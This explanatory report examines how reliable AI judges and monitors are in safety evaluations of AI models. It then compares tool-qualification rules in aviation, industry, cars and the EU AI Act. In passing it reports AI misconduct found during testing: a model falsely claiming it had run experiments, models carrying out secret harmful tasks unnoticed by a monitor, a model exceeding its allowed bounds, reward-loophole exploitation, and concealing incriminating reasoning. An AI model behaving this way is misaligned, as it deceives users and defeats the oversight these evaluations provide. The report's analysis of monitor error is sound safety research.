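UK results are inconclusive. For the second year running, the FRC rated at least 89% of the audits it inspected at each of the Big Four as good or needing only limited improvements. There was no sudden jump like the American one, but the UK firms had less room to improve and the FRC uses a different scale.

The draft inspection reports would help most. If EY's draft listed many more deficient audits than the final report, someone removed findings. The firm's objections and the PCAOB's replies should show whether there was a good reason. Kramer suggests that the audit committees of EY's client companies ask for these documents, and that Congress could investigate too.

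If the drafts and final reports match, the inspectors themselves may still have become more lenient. To test this, the PCAOB could ask experienced inspectors to review a mix of audit files from both years without telling them the original findings or, as far as possible, the year. If the 2025 files still had far fewer deficiencies, the audits probably did improve. The PCAOB selects most audits by risk, so the comparison would have to allow for changes in which audits it chose. Later corrections to companies' accounts would be a further check, but they are rare and may take years to appear.

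Even if the improvement is real, AI may not have caused it. EY also standardised its audits, cut unnecessary steps and spent more on training and pay. CFO Dive reports that EY began introducing generative and agentic AI only in 2026, too late to affect the 2025 inspections, so only its older kinds of AI could have contributed. To isolate their effect, EY would have to compare audits that used them with similar audits that didn't, which requires the kind of monitoring the FRC found missing at the largest UK firms.

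## Who checks the AI judges inside safety evaluations of AI models?

The companies that use AI judges do most of the checking, and they publish little about what they find. Before an AI company releases a new model, it tests whether the model helps with dangerous requests, deceives users or gets around restrictions. The tested model is the producer, and another AI model, the judge, often scores its behavior. Some laws and codes now call for such tests, but none specifically requires companies to measure how often the judge is wrong.

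### Where does a judge's mistake enter?

Companies publish their test results in long reports called system cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes an "automated behavioral audit" that works roughly like this:

1. Anthropic keeps a list of about 2,100 scenarios, most of them written by people.
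2. An investigator, itself an AI model, acts out each scenario. It plays the user, can make up the results of the tested model's actions, and can rewind the conversation to try something else.
3. The tested model responds, over about 4,100 sessions in all.
4. An AI judge reads each transcript and scores it on several dozen qualities, such as deceiving the user or cooperating with misuse.
5. Anthropic averages the scores and compares them with those of earlier models.
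6. The company considers the averages, along with other evidence, when it assesses the risk of releasing the model.

The judge's mistakes enter the evaluation at step 4. For example, an early version of Mythos 5.1 told a user that one strategy for a browser game had won "in my runs", although it had run nothing. A judge that accepted this would give the transcript a good score for honesty. Step 5 averages that score with thousands of others, and a reader can't tell from the average that it was wrong.

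Anthropic prints a 95% confidence interval with each average, which shows roughly how much the average might change with a different sample of sessions, but not whether the judge makes consistent errors. If the judge overlooks the same kind of lie every time, adding sessions narrows the interval without correcting the average.

A safety evaluation can also go wrong because a scenario is unrealistic, or because the tested model notices that it is in a test and behaves better than usual. Both problems change what the model does. People can find a judge's mistakes by rereading a sample of transcripts, because those mistakes leave the transcripts intact.

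Anthropic warns against reading the averages as absolute measures. The judge scores transcripts on nearly every quality, so even a conversation about personal finance gets a score for harmful sexual content. The averages also depend on the mix of scenarios. They are useful mainly for comparing models, but a comparison cancels out the judge's errors only if the judge makes the same errors on both models.

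These tests can affect what a company does with a model. OpenAI now runs alignment evaluations that can block a model from internal use. Anthropic relies on more than its audit. It raised its assessment of alignment risk from "very low" to "low" because of incidents during cybersecurity tests, even though Mythos 5.1 had done better in the audit than Mythos 5.

### What do companies reveal about their judges?

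Anthropic identifies the judge in its audit as Claude Mythos 5, an earlier model from the same family as the one being judged. Mythos 5 was also an investigator, as was a variant of it without the usual safeguards. Experts read hundreds of transcripts during the wider assessment, but Anthropic doesn't report in its account of the audit how often people disagreed with the judge's scores.

Anthropic lists seven possible blind spots in the audit, including unrealistic scenarios, very long tasks and conversations in languages other than English. All seven concern what the audit tests rather than mistakes by the judge, though Anthropic presents the list as incomplete.

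Anthropic did measure one kind of judging error, favouritism. Researchers gave Claude models transcripts of bad behaviour and told them that either Claude or another leading model had produced each one. Mythos 5.1 graded the same transcripts about 0.1 points out of 10 more leniently when told that Claude had produced them. It was the first model since Claude Opus 4.7 to show a clear bias, so Mythos 5, the audit's judge, apparently showed no clear bias. That is reassuring, but the experiment changes only the label on a transcript, so it can't detect whether a judge overlooks the sorts of mistakes it would make itself.

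Another test, SHADE-Arena, comes closer to measuring a miss rate. The tested model receives an ordinary task and a harmful one to carry out in secret, while a monitor, Claude Opus 4.8, looks for suspicious behaviour. The researchers planted the harmful task, so they know what the monitor should catch. Anthropic reports the share of runs in which the model completes the harmful task unnoticed as a measure of the model's stealth, but the same runs also show how often the monitor misses. Researchers could test the audit's judge in a similar way by planting known faults.

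Anthropic reports that one of its checks failed: it had used AI models to look for loopholes in the simulated environments where it trains new models. During Mythos 5.1's training, staff noticed that some computer tasks rewarded the model for guessing passwords. They then found that about half of the computer-use environments rewarded cheating or made it possible. Older models hadn't been capable enough to find some of the loopholes, and Anthropic hadn't rechecked older environments after improving its procedure.

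OpenAI names some of its AI judges but not all of them. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) identifies GPT-5.4 Thinking as the model that looked for signs that Astra was reasoning about how it would be graded. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, judged whether simulated work sessions looked real. But OpenAI refers only to "our monitor" for its count of severe misbehaviour in those sessions.

OpenAI has tested that monitor on synthetic examples and says real traffic has triggered its highest severity level only by mistake. The card's alignment section gives neither a miss rate nor a false alarm rate for the monitor. OpenAI also warns that its graders change over time, so readers generally shouldn't compare scores from different system cards.

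With Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, Google reported that people had reviewed responses flagged by its automated safety tests and found mostly false alarms or minor problems. Reviewing only flagged responses is useful, but it can't reveal problems the judge missed.

Outside testers also use AI judges. Petri, an auditing tool that Anthropic released publicly, uses one AI model to probe the tested model and another to score the transcripts. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview includes a section of external comparisons made with Petri. The UK AI Security Institute used an internal version, Inspect Petri, to test whether Astra would attack real software projects during a cybersecurity exercise. Other AI models simulated the internet, so no real attack was possible.

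Astra went out of bounds in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they forbade it. In its summary of the results, OpenAI says that the tests were simulated and covered few behaviours, but it doesn't say who or what classified the runs, or whether people confirmed the classifications. If one of the two cases in the second group were a false alarm, the reported rate would be twice the true rate. A person could easily check both cases, and someone may have done so.

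Outsiders also review the system cards. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares that card with others from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. It assesses how transparent and verifiable the cards are, without testing the models. Such a review can identify missing information about a judge, but it can't reveal the judge's error rates.

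### What would good disclosure look like?

Some academic researchers do better with far smaller budgets. For *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), a person labelled 185 responses in English, Chinese and a mixture of the two without seeing the AI judge's labels. The sample deliberately included extra unsafe responses. The person and the judge agreed on unsafe responses with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

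The same paper shows why raw agreement, like a single accuracy figure, can mislead. The researchers had a second company's model judge 250 responses, and the two judges agreed on 95% of them. But one judge called 21 responses unsafe and the other 19, and these figures imply that only 14 responses were on both lists. Kappa was lower, at 0.67.

Comparing two AI judges with each other is also a weaker check than comparing one with people. *Unpredictable Safety* (2026) reports that a second AI model agreed closely with the first on 140 responses (kappa = 0.90). This agreement makes it less likely that the result depends on one model's quirks, but both models could be wrong.

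Disagreement between AI judges at least signals that their verdicts may be unreliable. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) relied on majority votes from three AI judges, but all three agreed on only about 22% of roughly 280,000 responses. If each verdict was a yes or no, three coin tosses would all match slightly more often, 25% of the time. The paper reports the agreement rate, so readers can decide how much to trust the votes.

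### Can a safety judge be no better than a coin toss?

*A Coin Flip for Safety*, a March 2026 audit, examined AI judges in tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety training. Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack produced a harmful answer. An AI judge decides which answers count as harmful.

Developers typically validate AI safety judges on ordinary safe and harmful answers. Jailbreak tests differ in at least three ways. The attack may produce garbled text, the tested model may write in a style the judge hasn't seen, and some harms are harder to recognise than others. Subtle propaganda, for example, may be harder to recognise than explicit violence.

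The audit used 100 harmful requests, five kinds of attack and four openly available models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. People rated the answers from 1, a clear refusal, to 5, full compliance, and the researchers counted 3 or above as harmful. They labelled 2,370 answers themselves and paid a labelling service for 4,272 more. They reviewed 90 of the service's labels and agreed with 95% of them on whether the answer was harmful.

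They then tested four AI judges on 2,746 of the answers, chosen so that half were harmful and half harmless for each combination of model and attack. On average, the judges did only slightly better than the 50% a coin toss would get. Accuracy also depended on which model had written the answers. On answers to plain harmful requests, one judge was right 45% of the time for one model and 58% for another.

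Changing the threshold between safe and harmful didn't make the judges reliable. One judge scored between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the attack, at ranking harmful answers from Llama 3.1 8B above harmless ones. A score of 0.5 means guessing, and 1 means a perfect ranking. Using several judges didn't solve the problem either, because on some requests they agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong.

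False alarms matter especially for an attack called Best-of-N. It tries many variations of a request, up to 10,000 in this audit, and keeps the answer a judge rates most likely to be harmful. Suppose a judge wrongly flags only 1 harmless answer in 1,000. After 1,000 harmless answers, there is a 63% chance of at least one false alarm, and after 10,000 it is almost certain, so the attack can appear to succeed without producing anything harmful. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before the researchers allowed for false alarms and the lowest afterwards.

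### How far does that result reach?

The "coin flip" describes the four judges' accuracy on a difficult set of answers. The researchers had people label only answers that another AI judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful, because labelling thousands of obvious refusals would have used up their budget. This left out the easy cases, so the judges would probably have been much more accurate on all the answers from a jailbreak test.

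The selection is less of a problem for the finding about inflated success rates. An attack counts as successful when a judge flags the answer, so flagged answers are the ones to check for inflation. But the audit can't show how many harmful answers StrongREJECT missed. The researchers corrected success rates by multiplying them by the share of flagged answers that were really harmful, which removes false alarms but doesn't add back misses.

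The paper also contradicts itself on that share. It counts 1,437 of the flagged answers as harmful and 5,205 as harmless, but describes these as 78% and 22% of the total. By the counts, 22% were harmful. The counts are probably right, because the paper also reports that the most harmless ratings were the most common. It also gives the total number of labelled answers as 6,442 in one place and 6,642 in others.

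The judges were old as well. One was based on Llama 2, from 2023, and another was Llama Guard 3, from 2024. The researchers left out proprietary models as judges and targets, partly because companies often suspended their accounts for submitting harmful requests. Some of the disagreement may also come from different definitions of harm. People counted an answer as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if the instructions it gave wouldn't have worked, while a judge built to look for useful instructions might reasonably have called the same answer harmless.

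### Do other studies find better judges?

Researchers have checked AI judges, though mostly on easier material or small samples. Biskupski and Kleber began with 37 models and eight kinds of judgement, including whether an answer was harmful or revealed personal information. They concluded that GPT-4o, several open models with at least 32 billion parameters and a few smaller ones agreed well with people when given a suitable prompt. But only one person labelled their 534 test items, and only 34 of the items involved jailbreaks. They also didn't test whether anyone could deliberately fool the judges.

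Content filters can also make even a powerful model unusable as a safety judge. The study had to exclude three of OpenAI's reasoning models because filters blocked the harmful material the models were supposed to judge.

More recent models have done well in some tests. For *Chain of Risk* (2026), three people and two AI judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, rated 80 examples. The AI judges agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with one another. Kappa between judges and people was 0.74 on whether the final answer was unsafe and 0.71 on whether the reasoning before it was unsafe. Eighty examples are enough to identify a very poor judge, but too few to measure a low miss rate with any precision.

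*SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether models help with scientific misconduct, has a larger human check, in which three people labelled 997 responses. All three agreed on 88% of them. People agreed least with each other, and with the AI judges, on requests with a hidden purpose. Judging those requests correctly is especially important in a safety test, because people with bad intentions have good reason to hide them.

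An AI judge's reliability also depends on the type of harm and the grading scale. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found AI judges better at recognising explicit violence than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026), Deng, Farber and colleagues had a model grade school students' science answers. Its accuracy fell from 76% with two possible grades to 57% with five. Anthropic's judge scores dozens of qualities on a ten-point scale, so good results on yes-or-no questions may not carry over to it.

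None of these studies tested Claude Mythos 5 on the transcripts it judged for Anthropic, or OpenAI's monitor on simulated coding work. Both are much more capable than the judges in the "Coin Flip" audit and may be far more accurate. But their task is harder, because a session with an AI agent can be long and the misconduct may be one command among hundreds.

### How can a company correct its reported rate?

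The formula from Lee and colleagues that corrects a judge's pass rate can also correct a reported rate of unsafe answers. The method dates from 1978, when Rogan and Gladen used it to estimate a disease's prevalence from the results of an imperfect test. Statisticians usually write it in terms of sensitivity (one minus the miss rate) and specificity (one minus the false alarm rate).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the correction from the two ways an answer can get flagged. The judge may correctly flag an unsafe answer or wrongly flag a safe one:

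reported rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge flags 10% of a model's answers as unsafe and has a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.95. The true rate of unsafe answers is (0.10 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.95 − 1), which is 0.05 / 0.80, or 6.25%. In 10,000 answers, 625 would be unsafe, and the judge would flag about 531 of them. It would also flag about 469 of the 9,375 safe answers, so nearly half of its 1,000 flags would be false alarms.

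The result is sensitive to small errors in the two numbers. If specificity were 0.93 instead of 0.95, the corrected rate would be 3.8%, and if it were 0.97, the rate would be 8.5%. A company should therefore include its uncertainty about the judge in the error bars. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) gives an example from outside safety testing, in which GPT-5.4 decided whether two comments on a scientific paper made the same point. On 164 labelled pairs, it had a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 97%. The researchers then calculated the correction 10,000 times with slightly different values to see how much the result might change.

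The correction also requires a judge that is better than guessing, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes. If a judge flags safe and unsafe answers equally often, sensitivity and specificity add up to 1 and the formula divides by zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the result is unstable even when the sum is slightly above 1. The correction can't fix results from judges as poor as those in the "Coin Flip" audit.

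Rare behaviour is also hard to measure because most of the error comes from false alarms, as *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows. If 1 answer in 1,000 is unsafe and the judge wrongly flags 1% of the safe ones, the reported rate will be about ten times too high.

A reported failure rate close to zero proves that the judge raises few false alarms, since those would have raised the rate, but it doesn't prove that the judge catches many real failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied an AI judge that checked conversations with transaction agents and recognised only about a fifth of the known failure patterns. The paper concludes that a reported rate of 0% from such a judge places no limit on the true rate unless people check some of the conversations themselves.

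### Why does the correction fail when models differ?

A judge's error rates carry over only to similar material, so a company can't safely measure them on one model and use them for others. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), which compared AI agents with and without a memory of earlier tasks, shows how far these rates can shift. The study used Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge, and a person then checked 855 pairs of responses.

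| | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe according to the person | 83 (9.7%) | 177 (20.7%) |
| Unsafe according to the judge | 114 (13.3%) | 287 (33.6%) |
| Unsafe responses the judge missed | 4 of 83 (5%) | 2 of 177 (1%) |
| Safe responses the judge flagged | 35 of 772 (5%) | 112 of 678 (17%) |

Memory made the agents less safe, but the judge exaggerated the effect. The unsafe share of responses rose by 11 percentage points according to the person and by 20 according to the judge. With memory, the judge rated 33.6% of responses unsafe, while the person found 20.7%. Correcting the judge's figure with error rates from the responses without memory reduces it only to 32%. The correction gives the right answer only with error rates measured on the responses with memory.

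OpenAI's comparison of Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol may have a similar problem. The company took 54,218 past coding tasks from its staff and had each model produce the next turn in a simulated setting. Its monitor flagged severe misbehaviour in 34 cases for Astra and 73 for Sol. OpenAI judged misbehaviour from the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before acting. But OpenAI also reports in the card that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in that reasoning.

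The monitor might therefore miss more of Astra's misbehaviour. If it raised no false alarms and caught 80% of Sol's severe cases but only 40% of Astra's, the true numbers would be about 91 for Sol and 85 for Astra, and most of the improvement would disappear. False alarms could also make the improvement look smaller than it was. If 27 of the flags for each model were false alarms, the monitor would have found 46 real cases for Sol and only 7 for Astra, a fall of 85%.

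These error rates are invented, and there are reasons to think Astra did improve. OpenAI believes that many highly destructive actions would be visible even without the chain of thought, and Astra also did better in several other tests. People could settle part of the question by reading all 107 flagged cases. To find what the monitor missed, they would also have to read a sample of unflagged cases, or plant severe misbehaviour in both models' transcripts and see how much the monitor catches. Planting is more practical at rates this low, because a random sample of a few hundred unflagged cases might contain no severe misbehaviour.

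### Does any law require a validated judge?

The EU comes closest to requiring checks on the AI judges used in safety evaluations, though it does not do so explicitly. Its AI Act requires companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them using standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. A voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed, explains how to comply. Under the code, evaluations should be scientifically rigorous, and their results should be valid and reproducible.

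The code sets no maximum miss rate for AI judges and doesn't specifically require companies to compare them with people. A regulator could still argue that a result isn't valid if nobody knows how often the judge is wrong. A company could comply by validating its judge properly, or argue that other evidence of rigour is enough.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risks and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and explain how far outside evaluators took part. The law penalises false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it makes an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, so an honest company that trusted a poor AI judge would probably not be penalised.

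New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version that legislators passed in 2025 would have made developers keep records detailed enough for someone else to repeat their safety tests. That would probably have meant recording which AI judge they used and what instructions it received. The governor then negotiated amendments that brought the law closer to California's, which emphasizes published frameworks.

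The US federal government has a testing framework too, but it is voluntary. A June 2026 executive order called for companies to give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders can't tell how the government grades its tests.

The rules on accuracy are broader for AI models than for the judges that test them. The EU requires evaluations of the most powerful models, and California requires large developers to explain how they assess theirs. Advice to validate the judge comes mainly from voluntary guidance, such as the International Network's best-practice guide. To check a judge, a regulator would need the transcripts, the judge's instructions and a set of human labels, but a summary published under California's law doesn't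 have to include any of them.

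## Do safety standards and AI law treat a checking tool more lightly than a producing one?

The main safety standards for aircraft software and industrial equipment treat checking tools more lightly than producing ones, because a checking tool can miss a fault but can't create one. The car industry's standard and the EU's AI Act don't make that distinction. The Act is strict about AI that judges people or protects them from physical harm, but it covers little of the AI that judges work.

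Engineers had to decide how far to trust automated checkers long before language models were used to review code. They use some tools to generate aircraft software and others to analyse or test it, and a mistake by either kind could leave a fault in an aircraft.

### How does aviation decide how far to trust a tool?

Aviation regulators in the US and Europe accept the DO-178C standard as a way of showing that aircraft software is safe enough. The standard requires a long series of reviews, analyses and tests. According to Rapita Systems, which sells software-testing tools, if a team uses a tool for one of these jobs and nobody verifies the output, the team must qualify the tool. Qualifying a tool means gathering evidence that it does what the team needs, and a companion standard, DO-330, sets out what evidence is required.

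DO-178C has three criteria for tools:

1. The tool's output becomes part of the aircraft software, so the tool could insert an error. AFuzion's *DO-330 Introduction* gives the example of a tool that generates source code from engineers' models.
2. The tool automates a check, so it could fail to detect an error, and the team uses its results to justify dropping or reducing other work. That work may be another check or a development step that could affect the software.
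3. The tool could fail to detect an error, but the team relies on it only for the check it performs. Pothon (2013), in *DO-330/ED-215*, gives the example of a tool that checks whether code follows the project's coding rules.

The criterion and the harm that a software failure could cause together determine the tool qualification level (TQL). TQL-1 is the strictest.

| Worst effect of a software failure | Tool could insert an error | Tool justifies dropping other work | Tool only automates one check |
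|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic (level A) | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| Hazardous (level B) | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| Major (level C) | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Minor (level D) | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A tool that generates code for the most critical software must meet TQL-1, which requires about as much rigour as the software itself, but a checking tool never needs more than TQL-4, however much other work it replaces.

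Even TQL-5 requires the team to write down what it needs from the tool, install it where it will run, and test that it meets those needs. TQL-4 also requires a description of everything the tool does, more detail about its design, and verification that the tool matches the description. GitHub requires nothing comparable before a team lets Copilot approve code.

A checking tool needs qualification only if it replaces other work. *FTP 1055*, a discussion paper from an aviation software forum, explains that a team can skip qualification if it doesn't use the tool to meet one of the standard's objectives. The team can also skip qualification if someone independently verifies the tool's output, including the work the tool would otherwise have replaced.

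Suppose a team wants an AI system to review flight-control software at level A. If the developers treat its comments as suggestions and still do every required check, they don't have to qualify the tool. If the tool takes over the check for coding rules, it needs TQL-5. If the team also cuts some of its tests because the AI approved the code, the tool needs TQL-4. According to Pothon, a team that can't gather the evidence for TQL-4 may still use the tool at TQL-5, but can then claim credit only for what the tool checks directly, so the team in this example would have to restore the tests.

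DO-330 also covers tools used to check other tools. The forum, known as FAS, confirms that a checking tool needs qualification if nobody verifies its output and the tool it checks is at TQL-1 to TQL-4. A team that used an AI judge to test its AI reviewer at TQL-4 would therefore have to qualify the judge or verify its verdicts.

### Why might a checker deserve lighter rules?

DO-178C relies on several checks in a row, which Pothon calls "verification filters". A tool that generates code can introduce an error itself, but a checking tool's mistake can leave a fault in an aircraft only if someone has already made an error and every other filter misses it too.

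Suppose 100 changes to a program are faulty, and human reviewers miss 20 of them. If the team adds an AI reviewer that misses half of all faults, including half of those that people miss, 10 faulty changes get through. If the AI replaces the human reviewers, 50 get through. The AI's miss rate is the same in both cases, but its effect on how many faulty changes get through depends on whether it adds to human review or replaces it.

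Lighter rules are therefore easier to defend for a checker that adds to existing checks than for one that replaces them. A replacement has to be at least as good as what it replaces, and DO-178C makes this the purpose of qualification. LDRA's *DO-330 Test tool qualification for aerospace applications* quotes the standard as requiring "confidence at least equivalent to that of the processes" that the tool eliminates, reduces or automates. Pothon explains that the committee behind DO-330 wanted to encourage automation, because tools may be more reliable than people at some kinds of analysis, but also wanted assurance that the tools were at least as dependable as the manual work they replaced.

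The case for lighter rules is weaker when faults are common, because the same miss rate then lets more of them through. It is also weaker when the filters make the same errors, as the AI reviewers in the Django experiment did. In that case, a team that judged its protection by the number of filters would overestimate it.

### Do other industries draw the same line?

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems in industry, also distinguishes software development tools that can create faults from those that can only miss them. It has three classes. A T1 tool, such as a text editor with no other functions, generates nothing that contributes to the final program. A T2 tool, such as a test or analysis tool, can fail to reveal a defect but can't create one. A T3 tool, such as a compiler, produces output that contributes to the program. Users must assess how much they rely on T2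 and T3 tools and how those tools could fail, but only T3 tools need evidence that they conform to their specification or documentation.

An AI code reviewer that only comments or approves would be a T2 tool, and it would stay in T2 even if the team dropped other checks because of it, though the assessment of reliance ought to reflect the team's greater dependence on the tool.

ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, groups producing and checking tools together if a malfunction could introduce an error or leave one undetected. The manufacturer decides whether a tool belongs in this group, then judges how likely it is that something else would prevent or catch the tool's mistake. If the manufacturer has high confidence that something would, the tool is rated TCL1 (tool confidence level 1) and needs no qualification. Medium confidence leads to TCL2 and low confidence to TCL3, and both require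 the manufacturer to qualify the tool.

A carmaker could therefore use an AI reviewer at TCL1 as long as thorough tests would almost certainly catch anything it missed. If the carmaker later cut those tests, the same reviewer could move to TCL3. This approach reflects the difference between adding a check and replacing one better than IEC 61508 does, because the level depends on what remains to catch a mistake. Tool vendors can help with the paperwork. LDRA's *Test tool qualification for functional safety* lists an evaluation of the tool against the criteria, a statement of what users need from it and a plan for verifying it.

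### Can a tool qualify if its answers vary?

A language model may accept a piece of code on one run and reject it on the next. The 1992 version of the aviation standard, DO-178B, allowed teams to qualify only deterministic tools, which give the same output for the same input. In 2003 the US Federal Aviation Administration interpreted this more loosely, allowing the output to vary if every variation was correct. That could help a code generator that arranges its output differently each time, but not a reviewer that changes its verdict on the same code, because one of the verdicts must be wrong.

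DO-330, which replaced the old guidance on tools in 2011, predates AI systems that can review code as Copilot does. So do the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 and the 2018 edition of ISO 26262. These standards are best suited to a tool whose specification is precise enough for tests to show whether the tool meets it. A team could specify a maximum miss rate for a language model, but it would then need to run enough trials to estimate that rate.

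*Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026), which proposes a formal framework for AI in safety-critical work, cites DO-330 alongside statistical research that could help estimate a checker's miss rate. One of the cited papers, Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983), concerns tests in which nothing goes wrong. If a checker catches all n faults in a test, one can be 95% confident that its true miss rate is below about 3/n. For example, a checker with a 3% miss rate would have about a 5% chance of catching 100 faults out of 100 (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Showing with the same confidence that the miss rate is below 0.1% would require the checker to catch about 3,000 faults in a row, and those faults would have to resemble the ones it will meet in use.

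Frequent updates also complicate qualification. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a tool that uses formal logic to find errors in programs, warns that each release that changes the tool's capabilities may need a new qualification. That tool's developers can at least keep using an old version, but a team whose vendor replaces the model behind an AI reviewer may not have that option. *Foundation Models for Software Engineering of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) points out that qualification is expensive, and slow compared with the pace of new language models. It calls for regulators and AI experts to adapt the standards, for example by requiring teams to monitor a model's confidence when it generates code.

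Aviation and automotive bodies have concentrated on AI inside the vehicle. In November 2025 the EU Aviation Safety Agency proposed its first detailed guidance on making AI in aviation trustworthy. ISO/PAS 8800, a specification published in December 2024, deals mainly with AI built into road vehicles. An AI reviewer used only during engineering work raises a different problem, for which the older rules for tools are still the most relevant.

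### Which safety checkers does the EU AI Act cover?

The AI Act's main requirements for accuracy apply to systems it classes as high-risk. Providers of these systems must manage risks, keep technical records, achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and state that level in the instructions for use. The Act sets no maximum miss rate, but these requirements go further than most rules for AI reviewers and code checkers.

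An AI system can be high-risk because it is a safety component. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, a component of a product or AI system is a safety component if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure would endanger them.

Many safety components are checkers. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives the example of AI that uses sensors to supervise another safety system. The draft also counts false negatives, such as failing to notice a danger, as malfunctions. The Commission published it on 19 May, before the July amendment. Ahmadi and Haas (2026) point out that the draft creates no new obligations, and the Commission notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret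 the Act authoritatively.

Under this part of the Act, a safety component is high-risk only if it belongs to a type of product that EU safety law subjects to outside assessment or an equivalent procedure. AI that predicts a dangerous rise in pressure and shuts down industrial equipment could qualify, but AI that checks only non-safety aspects of quality does not. The July amendment makes this exclusion explicit and adds that a system still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety.

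An AI system that reviews a lift's software before release seems to fall outside the definition, because it is a tool for making the lift and not a component of it. Someone could still get hurt if the system missed a fault, so a regulator might argue that the new clause on dangerous failures covers it. But the definition still refers to a component, so the engineering standards for tools are a more natural place to regulate the system.

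The Act also covers safety components in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The draft limits this coverage to operators that an EU country has identified as critical. Under the draft, providers should also consider whether a backup could prevent the harm, an approach that resembles aviation's reasoning about added checks.

The draft's examples don't apply this idea consistently. AI that predicts when roads need maintenance is outside the high-risk class because it is only one of several safeguards. AI that detects heavy objects on weak bridges is high-risk, although the draft describes it as an "additional safety component" that isn't needed to manage the bridge. The difference may be that a missed object could lead directly to a collapse. If so, being an added check isn't enough to keep a system out of the high-risk class.

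### When is AI that judges people high-risk?

Annex III of the EU AI Act lists uses of AI that could seriously affect people's safety or rights. In several of them, AI acts as a checker that grades or screens people. It may mark exams, select job applicants, evaluate workers, assess creditworthiness or decide who qualifies for public benefits. Someone could lose a job or a university place because of a wrong verdict.

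Whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended use. According to the European Commission's draft, an AI tutor that only gives students feedback isn't high-risk, but it becomes high-risk if teachers also use its reports to decide final grades. AI that scores a person's creditworthiness is high-risk, while AI that assesses only a company's finances is not.

Article 6(3) exempts some systems that Annex III would otherwise cover. The exemptions are for AI that does a narrow procedural task, improves the result of finished human work, detects patterns or deviations in past decisions, or prepares for an assessment. The draft's examples show where several checkers and related tools fall:

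| What the AI does | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Marks exams that count towards a final grade | High-risk | It evaluates students |
| Rates the quality of employees' work for their employer | High-risk | It evaluates workers |
| Flags ambiguous questions in an exam that a teacher has written | Exempt | It improves finished human work |
| Flags unusual grades for a person to investigate | Exempt | It detects deviations |
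| Finds legal provisions for an official deciding on benefits | Exempt | It prepares for an assessment |
| Checks parcel labels and alerts only the employee in charge | Outside Annex III | It supports workers without evaluating them |

To stay exempt, AI that improves finished work may verify or refine it but not produce a materially different result. AI that detects deviations may prompt someone to reconsider a decision but not replace that decision without proper human review. A preparatory tool may supply general information but not recommend an outcome for a particular case. Adding a human supervisor doesn't by itself exempt a system.

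A system that profiles people, meaning it uses personal data to evaluate them, doesn't qualify for any of the exemptions. For example, AI that looks for inconsistencies in past decisions on benefits may be exempt, but AI that looks for inconsistencies in hiring while evaluating the recruiters is high-risk. A provider also can't avoid the rules by splitting a high-risk system into modules that look harmless on their own.

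Providers decide for themselves whether an exemption applies. They must document their reasons and register the system in an EU database. Authorities can investigate and penalise providers that misclassify a system to avoid the rules. The July amendment shortened the registration form but kept the duty to register.

Like DO-178C, these exemptions treat AI more lightly when it works alongside a human check. But under DO-178C, the treatment also depends on which other checks the team drops, while Article 6(3) relies mainly on what the provider intends the system to do. Suppose a school has two teachers mark every exam and then buys AI that flags unusual grades. The AI is exempt because it detects deviations and a person investigates them. If the school later drops the second marker, a wrong grade that looks normal may go unnoticed. The exemption could still apply because the provider's stated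 purpose hasn't changed. The exemption would be harder to defend if the provider had sold the AI as a replacement for the second marker.

### When do the high-risk rules start?

None of the requirements for high-risk systems apply yet. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2027 for regulated products and their safety components. The EU postponed both because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready:

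- The requirements for Annex III uses, including exam marking, hiring and critical infrastructure, now start on 2 December 2027.
- Those for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation narrowing the scope of the safety component* gives the same date for the new limits on what counts as a safety component.

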